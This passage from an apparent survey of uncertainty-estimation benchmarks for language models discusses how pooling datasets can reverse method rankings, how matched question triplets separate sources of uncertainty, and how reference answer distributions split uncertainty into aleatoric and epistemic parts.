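For example, sequence probability beat a variant of the degree matrix method by at least 0.014 on every task, and by 0.080 when all the tasks were pooled in equal shares. But it trailed by 0.079 in a pool of half GSM8K and half TriviaQA. A likely reason is that sequence probability is biased against long answers, and GSM8K answers are longer because they contain worked solutions. The model's error rates on the two tasks were almost the same (45% and 43%), so treating all the GSM8K answers as more doubtful doesn't help.

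The size of the shift needed is less certain. In the discovery half, moving about 13% of the pool from some tasks to others was enough to put the degree matrix variant ahead by 0.01. In the confirmation half, it took about 17%, and the mix that had changed the order in the discovery half did not change it there.

### Aligning the scores

If different scales cause the reversals, putting each task's scores on the same scale should remove them. Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each uncertainty score with its rank among the same method's scores on the same task. A rank of 0.9 means the method rated the answer more uncertain than 90% of the answers on that task. The conversion doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, and it leaves the order of the answers within each task unchanged. They fitted it on the discovery half and applied it to the confirmation half, and all 66 reversals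 disappeared.

They also proved why this works. Let *D<sub>k</sub>* be one method's lead in AUROC on dataset *k*, *q<sub>k</sub>* the dataset's share of the pool, *e<sub>k</sub>* its error rate and *e* the error rate of the whole pool. If each method's scores have the same distribution on every dataset, then the method's lead in pooled AUROC is

$$D_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\sum_k q_k\,e_k(1-e_k)\,D_k}{e(1-e)}.$$

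If every *D<sub>k</sub>* is positive, the pooled lead is positive for any mix of datasets. After alignment, which method ranked higher still depended on the mix for 347 of the 595 pairs of methods, because many methods really are better on some tasks and worse on others.

Alignment discards any information about which task is harder. For the easy and hard datasets, with error rates of 10% and 60%, a method that orders the answers perfectly within each would have a pooled AUROC of only 0.86 after alignment. This is because many wrong answers on the hard dataset would get lower ranks than right answers on the easy one. Alignment also requires knowing which task each new question belongs to.

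The result may not fully carry over to other models. Movahhedrad and colleagues ran a smaller test with Qwen3-1.7B, seven methods and 1,715 answers. In four pairs of methods, one method beat the other on all four tasks in the discovery half, but one of these pairs reversed in the confirmation half at a task mix fixed in advance. Sequence probability, which had won every task in the discovery half, trailed CCP by 0.037 with the original scores and by 0.026 after alignment, although the interval around the second figure includes zero. If sequence probability had also won every task in the confirmation half, it could not have trailed under perfect alignment. So either the alignment was imperfect or the winner changed on some task, and both are plausible with so few answers.

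### How far to trust the reversals

The released correctness marks are the weakest part of the reanalysis because they come from string matching. On CoQA, an answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the one stored answer, ignoring spaces at either end. A more lenient rule changed 676 of the 2,000 CoQA marks.

Movahhedrad and colleagues therefore repeated the comparisons with the lenient rules and with AlignScore. In the discovery half, 238 pairs had a winner on every task, and 62 reversed under some mix. With the original marks, 55 of the 62 also reversed at the same mix in the confirmation half, but only 13 did so under all three marking rules. The largest reversal among their chosen examples disappeared when the marking changed. Mean token entropy lost to a distance-based method by 0.123 under the original marks but won by 0.216 and 0.307 under the other two rules. The reversal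 between sequence probability and the degree matrix variant remained under all three.

The analysis shows that a method can win on every task and still lose when the tasks are pooled, even with real scores, but the 28% figure is weak evidence of how common this is. Apart from the small Qwen test, the language results cover a single model. Many of the 35 methods are close relatives, so the 595 pairs are far from independent, and the search included mixes that no real system would face. The result was different for an image classifier. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared four confidence scores on photographs with four families of corruption, such as blur and noise. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the same score won in every family in the discovery data, and all 15 winners stayed ahead in the confirmation data under every mix.

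A cautious designer might check every pair of datasets for reversals and assume that larger pools are then safe. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that this can fail. Suppose method A from the earlier example keeps its pattern on a third dataset, with scores of 12 for right answers and 13 for wrong ones, and a new method C has an AUROC of 0.71 within and across all three datasets. The more evenly a pool is spread, the more cross-dataset pairs it contains:

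| Pool | Method A | Method C |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two datasets, equal shares | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Three datasets, equal shares | 0.67 | 0.71 |

With two datasets, equal shares are the worst case for method A, and it still wins. It therefore wins every pool of one or two datasets, but it loses the equal pool of all three. The theorem extends this to any number of datasets, showing that two methods can have the same order in every smaller group and the reverse order in the full set. The LM-Polygraph data contained no such case, since checking all mixes of two tasks found every reversal. Checking two at a time is therefore a sensible first test, but a designer who wants a guarantee has to examine the full range of mixes. That is feasible with four datasets but can take a great deal of computation with many.

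### Two reports from autumn 2026

In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (September 2026), Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares tested a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options without writing any text. They gave it 6,020 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. Four of these, the WMDP sets, cover knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and the other six test practical biology research skills. The pooled AUROC was 0.820, but single datasets ranged from 0.62 to 0.86, and six of the ten were below 0.78. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares warn that the pooled figure makes the model look better than it is, because the model's confidence partly reflects which dataset a question came from.

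The published accuracies and AUROCs are enough to estimate how much cross-dataset pairs raise the pooled AUROC. Only about 18% of the pairs come from the same dataset, and their average AUROC is about 0.79. The cross-dataset pairs must then average about 0.83, so they raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.03. The macro-average is much lower, about 0.74, mostly because it gives the small, difficult biology datasets the same weight as the large WMDP ones. The pooled calibration error, 0.034, was near the bottom of the range for single datasets (0.033 to 0.193), partly because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

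Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, go further and decline to use pooled AUROC as their headline result. Their October paper concerns models that accept sound, images and video as well as text. They propose uncertainty scores based on how well the steps of a model's reasoning fit together and match the media in the question. The benchmark has four parts, on which accuracy ranges from about 40% to over 80%. Pooling changes which method comes out ahead:

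| Model answering | Method | Pooled AUROC | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Semantic Volume (spread of the sampled answers) | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Match between reasoning and media | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Self-Probing (a form of stated confidence) | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Combined reasoning score | 0.650 | 0.660 |

Ghinassi and colleagues say the rivals lead on the pooled data because their scores happen to follow the difficulty of the four parts. That explanation fits the decomposition, but the macro-averages differ by only 0.008 and 0.004, which is too little to conclude that the proposed scores are better. The macro-average also gives the open-answer part, with 200 test questions, as much weight as the visual part, with 1,184, and the proposed scores do well on the open-answer part. The methods seem about equally good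 within each part, and the rivals seem to rank answers better across parts.

The paper keeps pooled AUROC for some of its significance tests. The stated reason is that comparing two methods on the same pool largely cancels the effect of differences in difficulty between datasets. That effect would cancel if both methods ranked the datasets in the same way. But including cross-dataset pairs changes which of methods A and B wins, and the leads in the table above are also differences between methods on the same pool.

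A similar problem can arise within a single dataset. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares ways of detecting false statements, training and testing them on different slices of each dataset in turn. On six of seven datasets, the same family of methods performed best whether one averaged the slices' AUROCs or computed a single AUROC from their pooled scores. On the seventh, a hybrid method had the highest average AUROC, 0.731, but its pooled AUROC was 0.688, below the 0.728 of a version of CoCoA. That dataset has only 30 questions, so the difference may be noise. It may also arise because the scale of the hybrid's scores shifts each time it is trained.

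### What macro-averages and average ranks assume

A macro-average avoids cross-dataset pairs, but it weights every dataset equally, regardless of size or importance. The weights therefore depend on what the designers count as a dataset. MMLU is one of LM-Polygraph's four question-answering datasets, so it has 25% of the weight. If the designers had listed its 57 subjects as separate datasets, MMLU would have had 57 of 60 places, or 95% of the weight. That would have favoured sequence probability, which does best on MMLU, even though the answers were the same.

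A macro-average also counts a gain of 0.05 the same on every dataset, so a large gain on one can offset a failure on another. For Gemini's answers, Ghinassi and colleagues found that agreement between samples had a macro-average AUROC of 0.593, which suggests a weak but usable signal. However, the AUROC was 0.723 on visual questions and 0.451 on audio questions. On the audio questions, samples tended to agree more when the answer was wrong, so a system that used agreement to decide which answers to withhold would do worse than one that withheld answers at random.

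Average ranks address a different weakness. Some metrics have very different ranges on different datasets, so the dataset with the largest numbers dominates a plain mean. Ranking the methods within each dataset removes these differences in scale, but it also discards the size of each gap, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.2 if no other method falls in between. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) adds that the gap between first and fifth place often reflects a real difference, while the same gap between 21st and 25th usually doesn't.

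Ranks also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose methods D and E have these AUROCs, and a researcher then adds two mediocre methods that score 0.70 on every dataset:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Macro-average | Mean rank of two | Mean rank of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

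With only two methods, D has the better mean rank, and its failure on dataset 3 lowers its rank there by only one place. Adding more methods pushes D down to fourth on that dataset, and E moves ahead of D in mean rank although neither method's scores have changed. This matters in practice because uncertainty benchmarks often include several variants of the same idea. The LM-Polygraph outputs contain four versions of lexical similarity and three of the degree matrix method, and each extra version can change the other methods' ranks.

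The median would hide D's failure completely, since D's median is 0.81 and E's is 0.80. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows that this insensitivity also makes the median harder to rig. If developers train a model specifically for some of the datasets, every gain raises its mean, but its median rises only if the gains move enough scores past the middle value. Designers worried about cheating may therefore prefer the median, even though it is a poor choice for users worried about hidden weaknesses.

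The choice of average doesn't always matter. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables, ranks its models by mean rank and also by an average that puts the datasets on a common scale but keeps the size of the gaps between models. The two sets of results correlated at about 0.97. Such agreement is most likely when the same models are good on most datasets. Uncertainty methods seem to be less consistent. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 methods on four tasks with three models. The order of the methods changed substantially across combinations of task and model, although several poor methods stayed near the bottom throughout. An average can therefore be fairly safe for ruling out bad methods but much less safe for choosing between good ones.

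### When pooling is the right choice

Pooling is right when a system has to use one threshold for requests from different tasks. Such a system withholds every answer with an uncertainty score above the threshold, whatever the topic, so scores need to be comparable across tasks. One of the set-ups compared in *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (2026) used the same thresholds for medical, financial, technical and creative requests.

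Whether method A or B is better depends on whether the system can set a separate threshold for each dataset. Suppose the two datasets contribute equal numbers of answers and the system withholds the most doubtful half of all answers. With a single threshold, method A withholds everything from dataset 2 and nothing from dataset 1, so accuracy stays at 50%. Method B withholds 80% of the wrong answers, which raises accuracy to 80%. An operator choosing by pooled AUROC would correctly pick B, while one choosing by macro-average would pick A. But if the system knows which dataset each question belongs to and can set separate thresholds, method A raises accuracy to 100%, and the macro-average is the better metric to choose by.

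The same confidence threshold can also correspond to very different error rates on different tasks. When the model tested by Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares gave an option a probability of at least 0.9, it was wrong 3.9% of the time on the WMDP biology questions. On questions about the research literature, it was wrong 38.1% of the time, although only 21 answers were that confident. An operator who chose the threshold using the first dataset would greatly underestimate the error rate on the second.

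Even when pooling is right in principle, the pool has to resemble the traffic. A benchmark with 5,700 MMLU questions and 1,319 mathematics problems has the proportions that its designers found convenient, and few systems will receive the same ones. Designers can solve most of this problem by publishing the error rate on each dataset and the full table of *A<sub>ij</sub>* values, which has 16 entries for four datasets. A reader who expects shares *q<sub>k</sub>* can then compute

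$$w_i=\frac{q_i e_i}{\sum_k q_k e_k},\qquad r_j=\frac{q_j(1-e_j)}{\sum_k q_k(1-e_k)}$$

and put them into the decomposition to get the pooled AUROC for that traffic. This assumes that the questions within each task resemble the benchmark's.

The designers should also report the AUROC of a score based only on which dataset a question comes from, like the one that reached 0.77. An operator who knows the task can get that score by looking up the model's past error rate on it, so an uncertainty estimation method is useful only if it adds information beyond that score.

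## Separating sources of uncertainty with matched questions

Separate results for each dataset show where a method does badly, but not why. Suppose semantic entropy is worse at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones on requests for an example than on trivia questions. The many valid answers could be the cause, but the two datasets probably also differ in topic, answer length and error rate. Matched questions reduce this doubt because they are versions of the same question that differ in one source of uncertainty, with the topic, format and answer length kept the same. If the metric changes between versions, that source is the likely cause.

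### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* is the most complete test of this kind for language models. Its dataset has 539 triplets, each containing three versions of a question: one with a single answer, one with several answers and one that is underspecified. The example in the second row of the table comes from the paper, and the other two are invented to match it. The counts show how human checkers judged the candidate questions.

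| Version | Example | Accepted | Edited | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Which faction in the English Civil War supported the king? | 497 | 67 | 28 |
| Several answers | Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | 543 | 48 | 1 |
| Underspecified | Which faction in that civil war supported the king? | 348 | 218 | 26 |

In the first version, the only source of uncertainty should be what the model doesn't know. The second adds a free choice between valid answers. The third leaves out a detail the model needs, so the right response is to ask which war the user means.

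The researchers started from 592 questions in *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), each with a list of valid answers. For each question, they picked one answer at random and had GPT-5 rewrite the question so that only this answer was correct. GPT-5 also turned the original into a request for one example, and made an ambiguous version by removing a key detail from the single-answer question. Graduate students then accepted, edited or rejected each question, and checked the single answers with Google searches. The ambiguous questions took the most work, because GPT-5 tended to remove so much that only a question like "Who said that?" remained, or so little that one reading was still obvious. If the students rejected any of the three versions, the researchers dropped all three.

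Five models answered each question in one short sentence. Each model's answers were similar in length across the three versions, so length is unlikely to explain differences between versions. GPT-5 marked the answers. On underspecified questions, it counted a reply as right only if the model asked for more information, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. A human who re-marked 450 answers agreed with GPT-5 at least 98% of the time on each version.

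The researchers then computed the PRR of 16 methods in four settings. Two settings use the single-answer or the several-answer questions alone. The third mixes single-answer and underspecified questions, since almost every reply to an underspecified question counts as wrong and a metric needs right answers to compare them with. The fourth combines all three versions. These are the means over the five models for eight of the methods:

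| Method | Single answer | Several answers | Single + underspecified | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| CoCoA (with token entropy) | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
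| Degree matrix | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |

Semantic Density estimates how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the one the model gave. Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages the negative log-probability of the sampled answers.

All 16 methods did best, on average, on the single-answer questions. Semantic Density ranked first on those questions but tenth on the full mix, and stated confidence fell from second to fifteenth. Monte Carlo sequence entropy led the full mix by 0.001, which is far too little to call it the best method. The drop in the two early leaders is clearer, and it means that anyone choosing methods from a benchmark of only single-answer questions would have picked the wrong ones for this mix.

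### Two opposite failures

Several valid answers make uncertainty scores too high. If *N* answers are equally good and the model divides its probability evenly among them, each answer *y* gets

$$-\log P(y\mid x)=-\log\frac{1}{N}=\log N.$$

A model that knows both factions in the English Civil War, and names each with equal probability, therefore gets a score of log 2, or 0.69. A model that gives G12C and G12D equal probability as the target of sotorasib also gets 0.69, although G12D is wrong. The score doesn't show whether the model knows two correct answers or can't tell which answer is correct.

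Methods based on agreement have the same problem. Two samples drawn from *N* equally likely answers differ with probability 1 − 1/*N*, so with ten desert animals 90% of the pairs disagree. Hybrid methods can compound the error. If *N* rises from 2 to 10, log *N* grows by a factor of 3.3, but its product with the disagreement rate grows by a factor of six.

Yang and colleagues had already found signs that models spread probability across valid answers. As the number of valid answers grew, the highest probability that models gave to a correct answer fell, but the sum of the five highest probabilities stayed about the same.

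Underspecified questions make uncertainty scores too low because the model usually settles on one interpretation instead of spreading its probability over several. If a question doesn't specify which civil war it is about, and the model assumes the English one and answers "the Royalists" every time, its token probabilities are high and its samples agree. In *Why Don't You Know?*, answers to underspecified questions got lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers did.

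Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%. But the prompt included the instruction "Provide only the answer", which discourages questions, so the rates are weak evidence of how often these models would ask in an ordinary chat. The instruction may also have made them more likely to answer only one reading of a question.

The scores are also less blind to ambiguity than the PRRs suggest. GPT-4.1 got 28 of the single-answer questions wrong and asked for no clarification on any of the 539 underspecified ones, so 95% of the wrong answers in that mix are replies to underspecified questions. With the decomposition of pooled AUROC, the published figures show how well a score separates those replies from right answers to clear questions:

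| Model | Sequence probability, ordinary errors | Sequence probability, underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For GPT-4.1, sequence probability separates underspecified questions from correctly answered ones as well as it separates ordinary errors from them. Yet adding the underspecified questions lowered its PRR from 0.495 to 0.424. It also raised the share of wrong answers from 5% to 53%, and PRR can change with that share even if the ranking is just as good. So some models do fail on ambiguous questions, but the fall in PRR probably overstates the failure.

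### Exceptions and newer models

The harm from several valid answers also varies a great deal between models. These are the PRRs for two methods:

| Model | Sequence probability, single | Sequence probability, several | Stated confidence, single | Stated confidence, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.564 | 0.461 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
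| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.707 | 0.206 | 0.764 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.495 | 0.284 | 0.855 | 0.295 |

For sequence probability, the two strongest models account for almost 90% of the total fall. Seven of the 16 methods did slightly better on several-answer questions with Qwen, and four did with the small Llama, though never by more than 0.064. The researchers suggest that a small model may have learned only one valid answer and repeat it, while a larger one has learned several and spreads its probability among them. This explanation fits the log *N* argument but remains a guess, which could be tested by counting the distinct valid answers in each model's samples.

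The strongest models also make few errors, so their results are less stable. GPT-4.1's PRR of 0.855 for stated confidence depends on how 28 wrong answers rank among 511 right ones. Replacing a few questions could change that score noticeably, but is unlikely to explain a fall to 0.295.

A smaller experiment with two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, covered only five methods because the models' token probabilities aren't available. All five again did best on single-answer questions, but stated confidence held up much better than before. With GPT-5.4, it fell from 0.625 on those questions to 0.542 in the full mix, while the best method on single-answer questions, which measures how much the samples differ in meaning, fell from 0.745 to 0.385. With GPT-5.6, stated confidence led the full mix by 0.422 to 0.277. Stated confidence was therefore the best of the five methods with both newer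 models, although it had ranked fifteenth of 16 on average with older ones. The two opposite failures may well persist, but a ranking of methods from the older models is a poor guide to current ones.

### What looser comparisons add

Yang and colleagues first published MAQA as a standalone test of 2,042 questions that ask for a complete list of answers, such as all the judges in the first season of a talent show. They compared AUROCs on these questions with those on separate single-answer datasets about similar subjects. The average AUROC for the entropy of each answer's first token fell from 0.664 on the single-answer datasets to 0.612 on MAQA, and the AUROC for stated confidence fell from 0.624 to 0.594. The AUROC for agreement between samples barely changed (0.787 to 0.781).

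That last result seems to contradict the triplets, where methods based on agreement performed much worse. This is probably because a model that can name all three judges can give the same list each time, whereas a model asked for one judge may pick a different one each time. Several valid answers are therefore mainly a problem for these methods when the user wants only one.

The stable average for agreement also hides large changes in opposite directions. On world knowledge, the AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.621 with Qwen1.5-7B and rose from 0.758 to 0.850 with Mistral 7B. Because the single-answer and several-answer sets contain different questions, nobody can tell how much of either change comes from the number of answers.

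Yang and colleagues also used AmbigQA, a dataset in which questions have several answers because they are ambiguous. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of the highest token probability fell from 0.817 on single-answer questions to 0.696 on MAQA's world-knowledge lists, but only from 0.792 to 0.772 within AmbigQA. They attribute the smaller drop to the model picking one reading of an ambiguous question and answering that. This supports the account of underspecified questions from the triplets, using different questions and an older model. Later versions of both datasets add estimated answer probabilities, which allow a more direct test.

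#### Asking the model why it is uncertain

A model could also name the source of its uncertainty instead of reporting a number. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, which tests this on 18 models with over 3,500 questions. The model must answer, declare "data uncertainty" because the question lacks information, or declare "model uncertainty" because the question is clear but too hard for it. "Model uncertainty" is the correct label for any answerable question that the model fails, so the questions it applies to can differ between models.

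Ren and colleagues report an F1 score for each label. To compute it they use only the unanswerable questions and the answerable ones that the model failed, and they give the two groups equal weight. These are some of their results:

| Model and tasks | Data uncertainty F1 | Model uncertainty F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, knowledge | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, knowledge | 69.8 | 4.0 |
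| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, reasoning | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that many models are reasonably good at recognizing data uncertainty and much worse at recognizing model uncertainty. The first claim is too generous. A program that declared data uncertainty for every question would identify all the unanswerable questions and be right half the time, giving it an F1 of 66.7 for data uncertainty and 0 for model uncertainty. Qwen3-8B scores 69.8 and 4.0, and the large Qwen model in thinking mode scores 68.1 and 0.0. These scores are barely different from the program's, so both models mostly attribute uncertainty to the question.

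Ren and colleagues found both kinds of mistake when they read the models' reasoning. One problem was to find the total weight of chocolates that two people made, given only the ratio between their speeds. Models introduced a variable for the missing speed, couldn't reach an answer, and attributed this to their own limits. Another question was which joke someone had removed on a leap day from Wikipedia's page about dragons. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't answer it described the question as vague.

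Thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, lowered the average of the two F1 scores on reasoning tasks for all five sizes of Qwen3. It raised the average on knowledge tasks for four of the five. Ren and colleagues suspect that training on problems with solutions leads a model to expect a solution, so when it fails to find one, it attributes the failure to the question.

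UA-Bench's questions are not matched. The answerable reasoning problems come from mathematics olympiads, while the unanswerable ones are school and competition problems with a condition removed. A model could score well by declaring model uncertainty for anything that looks like an olympiad problem. A triplet prevents this because its answerable and unanswerable versions share a topic and style.

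#### Breadth without a common scale

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) chose broad coverage over close matching. They combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions and grouped the questions into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. One missing-context question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model withheld a definite answer.

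Across 20 models, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and they often invented the missing information. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the spread between scenarios suggests that one kind of unanswerable question shouldn't be used to represent them all.

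AbstentionBench contains some matched pairs. For three mathematics and science datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues kept each original problem and added a copy with everything before the final question removed. The copy is much shorter, so the pair differs in length as well as answerability. A second weakness is the judge, which decides whether a reply counts as abstaining and was right on 88% of a hand-marked sample. Its mistakes matter most where recall is close to zero or one, or where two models differ by only a few points.

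Abstention also measures behavior, and a model may not act on the information it has. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. A probe might therefore detect unanswerable questions that the model goes on to answer.

#### Controlling the answers

Tests of instruction following also need to control for differences between the answers. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, point out that existing benchmarks mix uncertainty about following the instruction with other factors. For example, if a user asks for a summary without commas, a reply that uses commas may also be longer or a worse summary. An uncertainty score that reacts to length or quality would then appear to detect the broken rule.

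Heo and colleagues therefore built controlled data that separates such factors, alongside a more realistic version. Existing methods performed worst when the model broke an instruction subtly. Reading the model's internal states helped somewhat, but not enough in the harder cases. The design follows the same logic as the triplets, but varies the severity of the error while keeping the rest of the reply comparable. The results also show that labelling a reply only as wrong is too coarse for some tasks.

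### Do the categories hold still?

All these tests assume that a question's source of uncertainty is fixed. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that it isn't. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out doesn't name a country. If the chatbot has to answer from the conversation so far, the resulting uncertainty is irreducible (aleatoric). If it can ask a question or run a search, the same uncertainty is reducible (epistemic). It becomes aleatoric again once the chatbot decides to stop asking. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an older argument from engineering that the two labels only reflect which uncertainties a modeller plans to reduce.

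Researchers disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty, even outside conversational settings. Suppose only two networks remain plausible, one certain that the answer is "cat" and the other certain that it is "dog". Epistemic uncertainty is then as high as possible if it is measured by disagreement between the networks, but nearly zero if it is measured by how many networks remain plausible. A benchmark meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty therefore needs a stated definition of it.

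*Why Don't You Know?* defines sources of uncertainty by the action they call for, such as searching, giving any valid answer or asking the user. These categories don't depend on whether the uncertainty is reducible in principle. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly suggest starting from a practical task and choosing uncertainty scores to suit it.

The reply works, but it makes the label depend on the situation as well as the question. A program that processes thousands of stored requests overnight has nobody to ask, so it may do best to answer every likely reading of an ambiguous request. A British or American user who only wants the year of the Harry Potter film needs no follow-up question, because the film came out in 2001 in both countries. A question that is labeled as model uncertainty in UA-Bench, where models have no tools, might be easy with a search engine. Benchmark designers can handle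 this by stating who the user is, which tools the system has and how precise the answer must be.

A question can also have more than one source of uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B got 31% of the single-answer questions wrong, so it would probably get many of the underspecified ones wrong even after the user had clarified them. In those cases the model should ask first and then search, but a single label can't represent both steps. Ren and colleagues left out such cases to keep their labels clean.

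### What isolation costs

The triplets cover only short factual questions in English, so they don't show whether the same failures occur in summaries, long answers, other languages or multi-step tasks. Reasoning models were tested only in the small test with five methods.

The two versions of a question also differ in wording, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of the missing information. GPT-5 drafted all of the underspecified candidates, and human checkers edited 37% of them. Many contain a phrase such as "that region" or "those tournaments" with nothing earlier for it to refer to. A user who forgets to mention a country doesn't leave such a phrase in the question. A method might learn to spot these phrases and still miss ordinary ambiguity, or a model might treat the phrase as a slip and guess.

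The triplets also don't measure how often each source of uncertainty occurs in actual use. The researchers describe the full mix as realistic, but they chose to split it into equal thirds. Some outside evidence suggests that ambiguity is common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, are ambiguous. But that figure includes ambiguities as mild as the Harry Potter one, and people may write to a chatbot differently from how they search.

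Which method is best can depend on how often each source of uncertainty occurs. For GPT-4.1, stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.92 on ordinary errors but only about 0.65 on underspecified questions, while sequence probability has about 0.72 and 0.73, respectively. In the published half-and-half mix, sequence probability leads by 0.73 to 0.66. If only 5% of the questions were underspecified, stated confidence would lead by 0.78 to 0.73, based on the same figures. The two methods perform equally well when about 11% of the questions are underspecified. That threshold is rough because it depends on GPT-4.1's 28 ordinary errors, but an operator choosing between the methods would need to know whether the share of underspecified questions in real traffic is above or below it.

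## Testing against known answer probabilities

Matched questions can show that having several valid answers disturbs an uncertainty score, but each answer is still marked only right or wrong. That is too coarse for a question such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. One model might name each of them about a third of the time, and another might say "oxygen" every time. Both models would always be right, so AUROC would have no wrong answers to rank against the right ones. The first model would have a semantic entropy of 1.1, and the marks wouldn't show whether that is too high.

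A reference distribution gives each possible answer its true probability, so evaluators can check whether the model's answers are spread out as much as they should be. These probabilities are hard to obtain. Researchers have either estimated them from text or built artificial worlds in which they can calculate them.

### Splitting uncertainty into two measurable parts

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, took the first route. They group answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and write *p* for the model's distribution over the groups and *p\** for the true one. The cross-entropy between the two distributions then splits into two parts:

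$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can reduce. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the true one. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the model gives too little probability to answers that are likely under the true distribution.

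This separates the Civil War and sotorasib examples, which both have a predictive entropy (the entropy of *p*) of 0.69. If the two factions are in fact equally likely, a model that names them equally often has an aleatoric part of 0.69 and an epistemic part of zero. The model divided between G12C and G12D has an aleatoric part of zero and an epistemic part of 0.69.

This definition differs from the ensemble formula, which measures epistemic uncertainty by disagreement between models. The definition here compares a model's predictions with the true answer probabilities, so a perfectly self-consistent model can still have high epistemic uncertainty.

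### Why entropy works when one answer is right

If only one answer *y\** is right, the true distribution has no entropy, and the epistemic part reduces to

$$\mathrm{EU}=-\log p(y^*).$$

High predictive entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. A distribution with high entropy can't put much probability on any one answer, including the right one. If *α<sub>δ</sub>* is the largest probability a single answer can have when the entropy is at least *δ*, then

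$$H(p)\ge\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{EU}\ge-\log\alpha_\delta.$$

For example, if there are four possible answers and the entropy is 1.25 or more, no answer has a probability above 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore at least 0.69, whichever answer is right.

Low entropy gives no such certainty, because a model can be sure of the wrong answer. But each confident error adds a lot to the model's average loss, the mean of −log *p*(*y\**), so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. If *γ<sub>δ</sub>* is the smallest probability the leading answer can have when the entropy is at most *δ*, and *L* is the average loss, then

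$$\Pr\bigl(\mathrm{EU}\le-\log\gamma_\delta\,\big|\,H(p)\le\delta\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{L}{-\log(1-\gamma_\delta)\,\Pr(H(p)\le\delta)}.$$

Suppose 80% of a model's predictions have an entropy below 0.198, which means one answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is wrong, the loss is at least −log 0.05, or 3.0. With an average loss of 0.3, at least 87% of these confident predictions must be right. With an average loss of 1.5, the formula guarantees only that 37% of them are right. So low entropy is least reassuring on questions where the model does badly, such as those in an obscure field.

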